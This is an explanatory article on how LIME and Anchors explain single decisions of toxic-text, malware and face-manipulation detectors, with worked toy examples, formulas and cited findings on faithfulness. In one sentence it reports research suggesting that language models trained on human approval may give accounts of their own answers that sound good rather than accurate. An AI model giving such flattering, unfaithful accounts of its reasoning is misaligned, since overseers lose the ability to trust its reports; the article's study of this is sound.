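# LIME and Anchors as explanations of toxic-text, malware and image-manipulation detectors

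## What is an explanation of a detector's decision, and when is it faithful?

LIME and Anchors explain single decisions of a machine-learning classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Both methods send the classifier many altered copies of an input and record how its answer changes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) produces a short list of weighted features. For a toxic comment, these might be the words that pushed the classifier towards "toxic" and the words that pushed it the other way. Anchors produces an if-then rule, such as "if these words occur, the label will almost always be 'toxic'". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and the rules in *Anchors* (2018).

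A detector is a classifier that flags an input as toxic, malicious or manipulated, usually with a score between 0 and 1. Somebody often has to act on that score, but it doesn't show why the model assigned it.

### Three detectors and their readers

The best-known detector of toxic text is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until December 31, 2026. Perspective API takes a short text and returns a number. In the sample request from Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a comment receives a toxicity score of 0.9 out of 1.0. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone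 out of a discussion.

The toxicity score is easy to misread. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it does not track how common or severe harm is, or how many human annotators would agree on the label. The score can also be wrong. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity.

The person who reads such a score is often a content moderator. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, describe how platforms automatically remove content that the system flags with high confidence and leave everything else, including users' reports and appeals, to trained moderators. The moderator decides whether a post breaks the platform's policy or whether the system flagged it by mistake. The 25 Snapchat moderators in their study spent an average of about 18 seconds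 on a post, which leaves time for little more than a few highlighted words.

Malware detectors take in either a record of what a program does or a description of what it contains. *MalDetConv* (2022), a study of Windows malware, runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and logs its API calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to start a process or change a file. The detection model receives a sequence of up to 100 calls and returns a probability that the program is malicious. Other detectors use a list of an app's features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses in its code, without running the app.

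Malware analysts rarely stop at deciding whether a file is malicious. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals from 18 companies for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (2021). One worked mainly to block harmful files and addresses. Most of the others wanted to know what the program does or what techniques the attackers use, and a few sorted samples into known families or wrote reports for clients. Analysts who review alerts make a quicker decision at an earlier stage. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months in a university's security operations centre, where analysts, most of them students, decide whether the activity behind an alert is benign or needs escalating and record the result in a ticket.

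An explanation could help both an analyst and the detector's developer. For one malicious file in *MalDetConv*, LIME gave positive weight to several calls that list or open running processes, and negative weight to a call that looks up the user's name. An analyst can find those calls in the log and see what the program was doing at those points. The developer can use the same list for a different purpose, which *SoK* (2022), a study of explainability in security analytics, describes as checking that the model relies on relevant signs of malware and not on spurious ones.

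The image-manipulation detectors considered here take a picture of a face and return a score for whether someone has altered or synthesised it. The explanation is for an image examiner, who has to give an opinion on whether the picture is genuine and may have to defend that opinion in court. *XAI-CF* (Alam and Altiparmak, 2024), a survey of explainable AI in cyber forensics (the examination of digital evidence), lists four groups with a stake in explanations: the developers of the forensic tools, the analysts, the members of the court, and the parties to the case, including the accused. It includes the accused partly because a person who learns how a detector works can use that knowledge to evade it. Courts also have standards for evidence, and an explanation that only highlights parts of a picture may not meet them.

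### Post-hoc, local, black-box

Moderators, analysts and examiners all need to connect a detector's score to a part of the input they can recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation roughly as text or pictures that help a person understand how the components of an input relate to the prediction. These components need not be the quantities the model uses in its calculations. A toxicity model may turn each word into a long row of numbers, and an image model typically starts from three colour values per pixel. Nobody could make sense of an explanation in those terms, so LIME and Anchors use interpretable features: words for a comment, API calls for a behaviour log, and superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) for an image.

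Both methods give post-hoc explanations, meaning that they explain a model after training, without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, doubted that this would work for text or images. Ordinary language has too many words for a short set of rules to judge the sentiment of a sentence accurately, even without accounting for how a word like "not" changes the meaning of the words around it.

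The explanations are also local, meaning that each one describes the model's behavior on a single input and the inputs close to it, not the model as a whole. A word that matters a great deal to a toxicity model in general may contribute nothing to its decision on a particular comment, and that decision may depend on a word that usually matters little.

LIME and Anchors are black-box methods, which means they only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. These inputs are perturbations, copies of the original with some interpretable features removed or replaced. White-box methods, such as Integrated Gradients, need access to the model's weights or gradients. A researcher outside Jigsaw has no such access to Perspective API, but can send it altered comments and see how the score changes.

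This freedom has drawbacks, some of which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start. Local explanations of one model can contradict each other, because a flexible model may use the same feature differently depending on its context. Where the law or ethics demand an exact account of a decision, a black-box model may be unacceptable however well someone explains it. The owner of a remote service can also change its model without notice, and an explanation of the old version may not apply to the new one. Jigsaw retrained Perspective silently, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which rescoring one set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

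### The newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues argued for explanations using a classifier that appeared to work well. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism by the words in them. The posts came from 20 newsgroups, a collection of internet discussion posts that researchers often use for testing. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, which came from the same collection but were not used in training.

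LIME's explanation of one of the classifier's decisions prominently listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have no connection with religion or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the "Atheism" class, so the classifier could do well without learning much about the subject. Testing accuracy on held-out messages could not reveal this because they had the same headers. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, since the classifier then picked out the names of prolific posters.

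To test the classifier outside the newsgroups, the researchers collected 819 web pages from each class. Its accuracy on them was 57.3%, while random guessing would give about 50%. They also trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. Its accuracy was lower than the original's on the held-out newsgroup messages, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. Choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant deploying the one that did worse on the web pages.

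"Posting" is an artefact, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the classifier is supposed to detect. Detection models are exposed to artefacts because their harmful and harmless training examples often come from different sources.

### Faithful and plausible

The list of header words was valuable because it was right about the classifier. If LIME had returned "God" and "Bible" instead, most readers would have trusted a model that hardly deserved it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They warn that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that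 a defendant will reoffend, together with reasons for it, and assumes the prediction was based on them.

An explanation of a toxicity detector's score can be convincing but false. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text. Suppose a long comment gets a high score, and an explanation highlights an insult after that point. A moderator would readily accept the explanation, but it would be false because the model never received the insult. Something in the first 501 characters must have produced the score.

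An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented example, which they admit is extreme, of a system that colours the words of a text to show which ones mattered. It colours random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would find the colouring more sensible on the correct answers, trust those answers more, and do better at their task, yet the colouring would never reflect the model's reasoning. More generally, any explanation that tends to look better when the model is right will help users, whether or not it is faithful.

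An explanation can also look odd and still be faithful. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained a malware detector on 10,000 harmless Android apps from GooglePlay, Google's official store, and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets. The web address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards "benign". This makes no sense as a reason to think an app safe, since a malicious app can contain the address too, but it correctly described the model. The model was linear, meaning it adds up one weight per feature, so the weights can be read directly. It had learned to tell which store an app came from. When the researchers took the malicious apps from GooglePlay as well, the share of malware that the detector caught fell from 96% to 85%, so it had also learned something about malware, but less than its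 first results suggested.

Nobody can tell from the weights of most detection models why they made a decision, so an odd explanation could mean either that the model has learned something silly or that the explanation is wrong. For one benign file in *MalDetConv*, LIME listed IsDebuggerPresent, a call by which a program checks whether someone is examining it as it runs, among the strongest evidence for "benign". Malware makes such checks to avoid analysis, so an analyst may well find the reason backwards, but it may still be what the model learned from its training files. Neither the highlighted list nor the analyst's sense of what a good reason looks like can settle which is true.

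Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking moderators whether the highlighted words look right therefore measures plausibility, as does comparing those words with the ones human annotators marked. The same reasoning applies to the explanations that language models now write of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human approval may favour accounts that sound good over accurate ones.

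Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. A list of six words greatly simplifies a large model and is bound to mislead for some inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that only a full description of the model could be completely faithful, and asked instead for local faithfulness, a good match to the model's behaviour near the input being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise think it unproductive to keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still lists validating faithfulness as an open problem: researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions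 vary with the task and the model.

### From LIME to Anchors

Later in 2016, after publishing LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin set out a different way of judging explanations in *Nothing Else Matters*. They asked how often people think they can predict what a model will do, how often they are right, and how much effort it takes them.

By that standard LIME had a weakness, which its developers, Ribeiro and colleagues, described when they presented Anchors in 2018. A reader cannot tell which other inputs a LIME explanation applies to. In their example, a model judges whether film reviews are positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive weight in the sentence "This movie is not bad". That is reasonable for this sentence, but a reader who expected "not" to count as praise elsewhere would be wrong about "not good". The corresponding anchor is the pair "not" and "bad". Where both words occur, the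 model almost always predicts a positive review, and where either is missing, the rule makes no prediction.

Anchors has not displaced LIME. *MalDetConv* uses LIME because it was open source, widely cited and highly rated on GitHub, reasons unrelated to faithfulness, and leaves Anchors for future work. *MalGuard* (2025), which concerns malicious packages in the public repository of Python software, still uses LIME. Its output lists each suspicious API call with the file and line where it occurs, so a reader can check the code.

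## How does LIME explain a single decision?

LIME explains a decision by fitting a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the classifier only on inputs close to the one being explained. A detection model can be too complicated to describe as a whole and still respond in a fairly simple way to small changes in one comment or picture. The surrogate is usually a linear model, which starts from a fixed number (the intercept) and adds a weight for each feature that is present, and these weights are the explanation.

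### From one input to a list of weights

Ribeiro and colleagues' algorithm first splits the input into interpretable features, such as the distinct words of a comment. It represents each altered copy of the input as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each feature the copy keeps and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The original input is a row of ones.

LIME then makes a few thousand randomly altered copies of the input. For text, as Mardaoui and Garreau explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the software first picks how many distinct words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words. It removes every occurrence of each chosen word. LIME runs the classifier on each copy and records the score.

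Some copies differ from the original by a single word, and others have almost no words left. LIME is meant to describe the classifier near the original, so it gives each copy a closeness weight. The further a copy is from the original, the lower its weight and the less it influences the result.

A linear model over every word of a long comment would be hard to read, so LIME keeps only K features, a number set by the user. The original algorithm chooses them with Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights, which makes many of them exactly zero. When the penalty is very strong, every weight is zero. As it weakens, features enter the model one after another, and LIME takes the first K. The penalty also makes the remaining weights too small, so LIME then fits a weighted linear model to the K features without it.

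### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a single minimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[ \, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) \, \big]$$

Here x is the input and f is the classifier, so f(x) is the score LIME explains. G is the set of simple models that LIME may choose from, and g is one of them. The fit loss, L, measures how badly g imitates f near x, and π_x is the closeness weight that defines "near". The complexity penalty, Ω(g), grows as g becomes harder to read. The explanation, ξ(x), is the g that minimizes the sum of the loss and the penalty.

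For linear models the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z) \, \big( f(z) - g(z') \big)^2$$

Each copy appears in this sum in two forms. The classifier receives z, the actual text or image, while the linear model receives z', the row of ones and zeros. The sum takes the gap between their two answers, squares it, multiplies it by the copy's closeness weight and adds up the results over all the copies. The closeness weight comes from an exponential kernel:

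$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left( -\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2} \right)$$

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance zero has a closeness weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A small σ gives significant weight only to copies almost identical to the original, while a very large σ gives all copies about equal weight.

For text, D is the cosine distance between the two rows of ones and zeros, which depends only on the share of distinct words removed. The software also uses 2σ² in place of σ² in the formula. At the software's default width, a copy of a ten-word comment has a closeness weight of 0.98 with one word missing, 0.50 with five missing and 0.02 with nine missing.

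The complexity penalty is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, so it sets a hard limit on the explanation's length. Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing a huge number of possible sets, so LIME uses Lasso as a faster approximation.

### A worked example

An invented toxicity classifier gives a comment 0.9 when "you" and "idiot" are both present, 0.5 when "idiot" appears without "you", and 0.05 otherwise. Removing words from the comment "you absolute idiot" produces only eight versions, counting the original and the empty text, so there is no need to sample. In this example, all eight versions count equally and K is 3, so every word may stay in the explanation.

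If every copy has the same closeness weight, a word's weight is the average score of the copies that contain it minus the average score of the copies that don't. This follows from a formula that Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) derive in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*. The four copies with "idiot" average 0.70 and the four without it average 0.05, so its weight is 0.65. The averages for "you" are 0.475 and 0.275, so its weight is 0.20. Removing "absolute" doesn't change any score, so its weight is 0. The intercept is -0.05, which makes the linear model's average over the eight copies equal to the classifier's, 0.375.

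A moderator would therefore see "idiot" highlighted strongly, "you" weakly and "absolute" not at all. Each row of the table compares the linear model with the classifier on two copies, one with "absolute" and one without.

| Words kept | Classifier | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| "you" and "idiot" | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| "idiot" without "you" | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "you" without "idiot" | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| neither | 0.05 | -0.05 |

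For the full comment, the linear model predicts 0.80, which is 0.10 below the classifier's score. The gap exists because the two words interact: adding "you" raises the classifier's score by 0.40 if "idiot" is present and by nothing if it isn't. A linear model gives each word only one weight, so "you" gets the average of the two effects, 0.20, which is wrong in both cases. These weights already minimise the squared error over the eight copies, and using more copies wouldn't help.

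The classifier can also be written as a sum: 0.05, plus 0.45 if "idiot" is present, plus 0.40 if both words are. LIME's explanation of a sum is the sum of its explanations of the parts. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that when a score depends on p features all being present, LIME assigns each feature 1/2^(p-1) of that score, at least when all copies count about equally. With two features each gets half, so the joint 0.40 adds 0.20 to "idiot" and 0.20 to "you". If a detector needed five features at once, each would get a sixteenth, and the list might give little sign that the combination was decisive.

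Weighting the eight copies with the software's default kernel, which counts closer copies more, changes these numbers. "Idiot" gets 0.76, "you" gets 0.31 and the intercept falls to -0.20, while "absolute" stays at almost exactly 0. The prediction for the full comment rises to 0.87. Copies close to the original mostly still contain "idiot", and in those copies "you" matters a great deal, so the fit now reflects the interaction better for copies close to the original but is worse for those further away.

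K also changes the explanation. With equal closeness weights and K set to 1, LIME would keep only "idiot", still with a weight of 0.65, and predict 0.70 for the full comment. The explanation would not show that "you" played any part.

Subtracting a feature's weight from the classifier's score reliably predicts the score without that feature only where the linear model fits well. For one benign file that the classifier scored at 0.99, *MalDetConv* subtracts the weights of two API calls, 0.38 and 0.26, to predict the score without them. (The paper gives the answer as 0.37, but it should be 0.35.) In the toy example, subtraction predicts that removing "idiot" would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.25, but the classifier gives 0.05. For removing "you", subtraction predicts 0.70 and the classifier gives 0.50. These predictions are easy to check by running the classifier on the shortened input.

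In an early test by Ribeiro and colleagues on real text, LIME recovered over 90% of the features that deliberately simple classifiers were known to use.

### Features and the "removed" state

The formulas do not specify what counts as a feature or what replaces a feature that LIME removes from a copy. Both choices affect what the classifier receives, and so what the explanation can show.

For text, the features are words, and removing a word usually means deleting it. According to the LIME package's documentation, a user can instead treat each position in the text separately, so that a word may matter the first time it occurs but not the second. The software then replaces a removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". The documentation recommends this only for classifiers that use word order, as most modern toxicity models do. The Python library ferret, which wraps LIME for text classifiers,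 masks words by default. Deleting "you" from the toy comment leaves "absolute idiot", which people do write, while a placeholder leaves a string that may never have appeared in the classifier's training data. But a placeholder keeps the remaining words in their original positions.

The same software can process API-call logs. *MalDetConv* treats each log as a text and each call as a word. Removing a call can leave a log that no real program would produce. For example, a program cannot read a process's memory without first opening that process. The classifier still returns a score for such a log.

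Detectors that work from an app's features need a different approach, because a feature's absence is also informative. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) describes each Android app by 295 features: 259 API calls, 33 permissions and 3 intents, which are messages that an app can send or respond to. Each feature is 1 if the app has it and 0 if it doesn't. For one app that the classifier labelled as malware, LIME gave the largest weights to a call that reads the phone subscriber's identity (0.023), starting up with the phone (0.018), a call that reads the device's identity (0.013) and permission to read text messages (0.011). A call that adds an element to the screen had a weight of -0.011, which counted against the malware label. These weights are small, so no single feature changes the score by much.

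For tables of features like these, the LIME package draws new values for each feature according to how often they occur in the training data, rather than only switching features off. The row of ones and zeros records whether each value is the same as in the original app. If 5% of the training apps could send text messages, about 5% of the copies can too, whether or not the original app could. An explanation can therefore include a permission that the app does not request. The user also has to specify that the features are categories. Otherwise, the software treats them as continuous and sorts them into quartiles, which makes little sense for zeros and ones.

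For images, the features are patches called superpixels, which a segmentation algorithm draws first. The package uses quickshift by default. LIME then switches each patch off with probability one half, filling it with its own average colour unless the user chooses a fixed colour. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that if the filled patch looks much like the original, its weight may be near zero even when the patch matters to the classifier. This could easily happen with a smooth area of skin, which is already close to its average colour.

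LIME also samples images differently from text. Garreau and Mardaoui work with images of about 100 patches, and almost every copy is missing between 40 and 60 of them. At the default width, these copies all have closeness weights of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. A "local" explanation of a face picture therefore describes how the detector behaves on faces with about half their patches blanked out, which don't look much like the original.

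Such faces may also look unlike anything in the detector's training data, as Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025) point out in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*. When the score changes, it is hard to know whether the missing patch mattered or whether the detector was reacting to an unfamiliar kind of picture. For pictures that the detector flags as fake, Tsigos et al. suggest a different replacement for the removed patches. They add faint noise to the whole picture until the detector classifies it as real. LIME then replaces patches of the original with the matching patches of the noisy version, so every copy still looks like the same face.

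LIME cannot explain some model behaviour, however the user represents the removed parts of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no set of patches can explain the decision. A manipulation detector that relied on a faint noise pattern across the entire image would pose the same difficulty.

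### Settings and cost

A user of LIME has to choose the number of copies, the kernel width and K, and for images the segmentation as well. Many users probably leave the package's defaults alone:

| Input | Copies | Kernel width | Features shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 25, with cosine distance multiplied by 100 | 10 |
| Table of features | 5,000 | 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns | 10 |
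| Image | 1,000 | 0.25, with cosine distance | 5 patches |

The package also departs from the published algorithm. It offers Lasso as an option, but by default it adds features one at a time when K is 6 or less and otherwise keeps those with the largest weights in a model fitted to all of them. It then fits a ridge regression, which shrinks the weights slightly. Mardaoui and Garreau consider the shrinkage negligible when there are many more copies than words.

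Kernel width is the hardest setting to justify. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and they found the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their experiments, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and for it at widths above 0.2. Most readers of an explanation never see the width. For app features, the default can be very wide. With the 295 features of Fan and colleagues, it is about 12.9, so even a copy that differed from the original app in every feature would have a closeness weight of about 0.4.

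Segmentation matters at least as much for images, as Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. They studied a classifier that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. Earlier work had shown that such classifiers often rely on identification codes printed on the page, which is an artefact of the dataset. When the researchers drew the patches around blocks of text, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. When they repeated the explanations for those 15 pages using SLIC, another common superpixel algorithm, the code reached the top five on only 5 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. The code is small, and SLIC tended to merge it with the background. An analyst who saw only the SLIC version would probably have missed the artefact.

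The test covered one classifier and few pages, and documents are unlike faces. But a deepfake detector may also rely on a small area, such as the edge of a mouth, and an examiner can't know in advance whether the patches will isolate it. With more patches, LIME has more weights to estimate, and Telnoff and colleagues found that it needed more copies before repeated runs agreed.

More copies reduce this kind of noise, but each one requires another query to the classifier. The rest of the computation takes little time by comparison, and the total time doesn't depend on the size of the training data. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues could use 5,000 copies to explain a decision by a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, in under 3 seconds on a laptop. An explanation for Google's Inception image network took about 10 minutes. Hardware has since made image explanations much quicker.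 Tsigos and colleagues used 2,000 copies and 50 SLIC patches per face, and each explanation took 4.4 seconds on a single graphics card. With their noisy replacement patches the time rose to 20.8 seconds, mostly because producing the noisy picture takes many extra queries.

Remote services may limit how many requests a user can send. At one request per second, scoring 5,000 copies of a single comment would take about 83 minutes, far longer than moderators spend on a post. A comment with ten distinct words has only 1,024 possible copies, so a user could query each one once and reuse the scores, as long as the service always returns the same score for the same text. A comment with twenty distinct words has more than a million, so sampling is the only practical option.

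## How does Anchors find a rule behind a decision?

Anchors explains a decision with a rule, which is a short list of conditions that the input meets and that nearly always keep the classifier's label the same, however the rest of the input changes. To find the rule, it holds some features fixed, changes the others at random and counts how often the label stays the same. Anchors works with labels, whereas LIME can work with scores, so anyone using Anchors on a detector first has to choose the score at which an input counts as toxic, malicious or manipulated.

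### Precision and coverage

A rule's precision is the share of perturbations satisfying the rule that get the same label as the original input. (The precision of a classifier is something else, the share of its alarms that are correct.) Ribeiro and colleagues call a rule A an anchor for the input x if x satisfies it and its precision reaches a threshold τ, which they set at 0.95:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\big] \ge \tau$$

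Here f gives a label, not a score. D is the perturbation distribution, which determines how the input is altered, and D(z|A) is that distribution restricted to altered copies z that satisfy the rule. The term in brackets is 1 if a copy gets the original label and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of copies that keep the label.

A rule that fixes every feature of the input always qualifies, because it leaves nothing to change, but it applies to almost no other inputs. Anchors therefore searches for the qualifying rule with the widest coverage. Coverage is the share of all perturbations that satisfy the rule, so adding a condition can never increase it.

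For most classifiers nobody can calculate precision exactly, so Anchors estimates it from a sample of perturbations and offers a probabilistic guarantee:

$$P\big(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With δ at 0.05, as in the paper, there is up to a 5% chance that an unlucky sample makes a rule look precise enough when it isn't. A rule that does reach the threshold may still fail on up to 5% of the perturbations it applies to.

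*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that an anchor's precision is the same as "local sufficiency", one of the paper's general measures of faithfulness. So an anchor, unlike a list of LIME weights, comes with an estimate of how well it predicts the model's label. The estimate doesn't measure how the model arrived at that label.

### The toy comment as a rule

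The invented toxicity classifier gives "you absolute idiot" 0.9, but only 0.5 if "you" is missing and 0.05 if "idiot" is missing. Suppose that a score of 0.6 or more counts as toxic, and that each word outside the rule has an even chance of staying in a copy. These are all the possible rules:

| Words the rule requires | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 1 |
| "absolute" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
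| "idiot" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "you" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "idiot" and "absolute" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "you" and "absolute" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "idiot" and "you" | 1 | 0.25 |
| all three | 1 | 0.125 |

A rule that requires only "idiot" has a precision of 0.5, because half of the copies lose "you" and score below 0.6. Two rules reach the precision threshold of 0.95. The anchor is the one that requires both "idiot" and "you", because it has the wider coverage.

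LIME gave "idiot" a weight of 0.65 and "you" a weight of 0.20, which suggests that "idiot" matters about three times as much. The anchor gives a sufficient condition rather than a ranking. If both words are present, the label is "toxic" whether or not "absolute" is present. Some of the difference arises because LIME explained the score here and Anchors explained the label. If LIME explained the label too, with all copies counting equally, each word would get a weight of 0.5. That is again an average, because removing one word changes the label only if the other is present.

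The anchor also depends on the cut-off. If the platform lowered it to 0.5, "idiot" alone would become the anchor, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5, even though the model had not changed.

A coverage of 0.25 means that a quarter of the altered copies of this one comment contain "idiot" and "you", not a quarter of all comments. Some accounts of Anchors measure coverage on real documents instead. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review whose anchor is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. Here, 0.12 is the share of reviews that contain all four words. A reader needs to know which kind of coverage a tool is reporting.

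### The search

Each extra word in a text doubles the number of possible rules, so twenty words allow more than a million, and checking each rule takes many queries. Anchors therefore builds rules one condition at a time. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to everything. If that rule already reaches the threshold, the label hardly ever changes and there is no condition to single out. According to the documentation of Alibi, a Python library that includes Anchors, this can be typical of very imbalanced datasets. For example, if a malware detector labels almost everything benign, Anchors could easily return an empty rule for a harmless file.

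Otherwise Anchors creates a candidate rule from each available condition and estimates the candidates' precision. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play next. Each candidate is a machine. To pull its lever, Anchors draws one perturbation that satisfies the rule and sends it to the classifier. The payout is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the average payout is the rule's precision. Each pull uses one query, so Anchors tries to find the best candidates with as few pulls as possible.

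An algorithm called KL-LUCB chooses which candidates to sample. For each candidate, it keeps a range in which the true precision probably lies. It picks the leader, which has the highest average precision so far, and the rival, which is the other candidate whose range extends highest. It draws one more perturbation for each, which narrows both ranges, and repeats these steps until the top of the rival's range is no more than 0.1 above the bottom of the leader's. The leader's precision is then within 0.1 of the best candidate's with a probability of at least 95%. A poor candidate such as "absolute" soon stops receiving samples. The tolerance of 0.1 is necessary because some candidates, like "idiot" and "you" in the first round, are equally good, so more sampling would never separate them.

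Anchors then checks the leading rule against the 0.95 threshold. If the rule's estimated precision range includes 0.95, Anchors keeps sampling until the whole range is above or below it. If the rule falls short, the next round adds another condition.

The first version of Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues described in 2016, grew a single rule, so it could not undo an early mistake. It aimed for the shortest rule that passed. The 2018 version uses beam search, which carries the ten best candidates into the next round instead of one. It discards any candidate whose coverage is no wider than that of the best anchor found so far, and returns the anchor with the widest coverage.

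Most people run the official code, and Lopardo and colleagues found that its text version minimises the length of the rule instead of maximising coverage, partly because a collection of documents for measuring coverage is often unavailable. This makes no difference if each word outside the rule has an even chance of staying, since every word added to the rule then halves the coverage.

When a classifier is very confident, removing a few words doesn't change its label, so many equally short rules can pass. Lopardo and colleagues found that the code in effect picks one of them at random. They compared anchors for a simple linear classifier of reviews with the words that counted most towards its label, using an overlap score that is 1 for identical sets of words and 0 for sets with none in common. On Yelp reviews the average was 0.35 overall, but 0.80 on reviews where the classifier's confidence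 was below 0.75. Automatic removals are high-confidence cases, so in an audit of them each rule is probably one of several that would have served equally well.

### What replaces the free features

The guarantee depends on D, the method for altering the parts of the input that the rule leaves free. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace free words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. "You absolute idiot" might become "you complete idiot", which is still a sensible comment. Lopardo and colleagues found that the official code doesn't include this option. By default, it replaces each free word with the placeholder "UNK" half the time. Alibi offers the placeholder, similar words, or words that a language model predicts for the gap.

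The choice of replacement words can change the rule. If Anchors can replace "idiot" with "fool" or "moron", a real toxicity classifier may well keep its label, and the rule might not need to include "idiot". If Anchors can only replace "idiot" with a placeholder, the insult disappears and the label probably changes.

Repeated words can make Anchors leave a necessary word out of its rule because, unlike LIME's default, it treats each occurrence separately. Suppose the toy comment contained "you" five times. At least one "you" would remain in 31 of every 32 copies, so a rule requiring only "idiot" would have a precision of 0.97 and would pass. A moderator would conclude that "idiot" was enough, although the classifier does not flag "idiot" without "you". With four occurrences, the precision would be 0.94, and the rule would have to include "you". Lopardo and colleagues observed this when they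 ran the real code on a classifier that required both "very" and "good". When "very" appeared five times instead of four, it usually dropped out of the anchor.

For tables, Anchors fixes the features in the rule and copies the rest of the row from another real example. An app's remaining features therefore all come from one other app, whereas LIME draws each feature separately. This preserves most of the combinations found in real apps, but not those between the fixed and copied features. For example, a fixed call that reads the subscriber's identity could end up in an app without the permission it needs.

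For images, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the superpixels in the rule and lay another picture over the rest. They had argued in 2016 that this gives more robust explanations than grey or dark patches, even though the resulting images look nothing like real photographs. In one example the classifier still recognised a beagle when the background was replaced with an underwater scene or the sky. Alibi fills each superpixel outside the rule with its average colour unless the user supplies other pictures.

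Laying part of one picture over another is itself a manipulation, so a manipulation detector that correctly flagged such composites would call almost every perturbation "manipulated". Anchors might then return an empty rule for a fake face, while for a genuine one hardly any rule short of the whole picture would reach the threshold.

### Beyond the perturbations

A precision of 0.95 does not guarantee that a rule holds for inputs that the recipe rarely or never produces. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested anchors against every possible input. They translated boosted trees, which are classifiers that add up the results of many small decision trees, into logical constraints, and used a solver to look for any input that satisfied the rule but got a different label. In one example, a classifier sorted animals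 into classes, and the anchor for labeling a pit viper a reptile was "no hair, no milk, not toothed and no fins". A toad in the same dataset also met these conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

The solver found at least one such exception for 80.5% of the rules on income data, 84.4% and 99.4% on two datasets about reoffending, and 99.7% on German credit data, but only 3.0% on loan data. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) reports a similar figure for the income data, about 87.0%.

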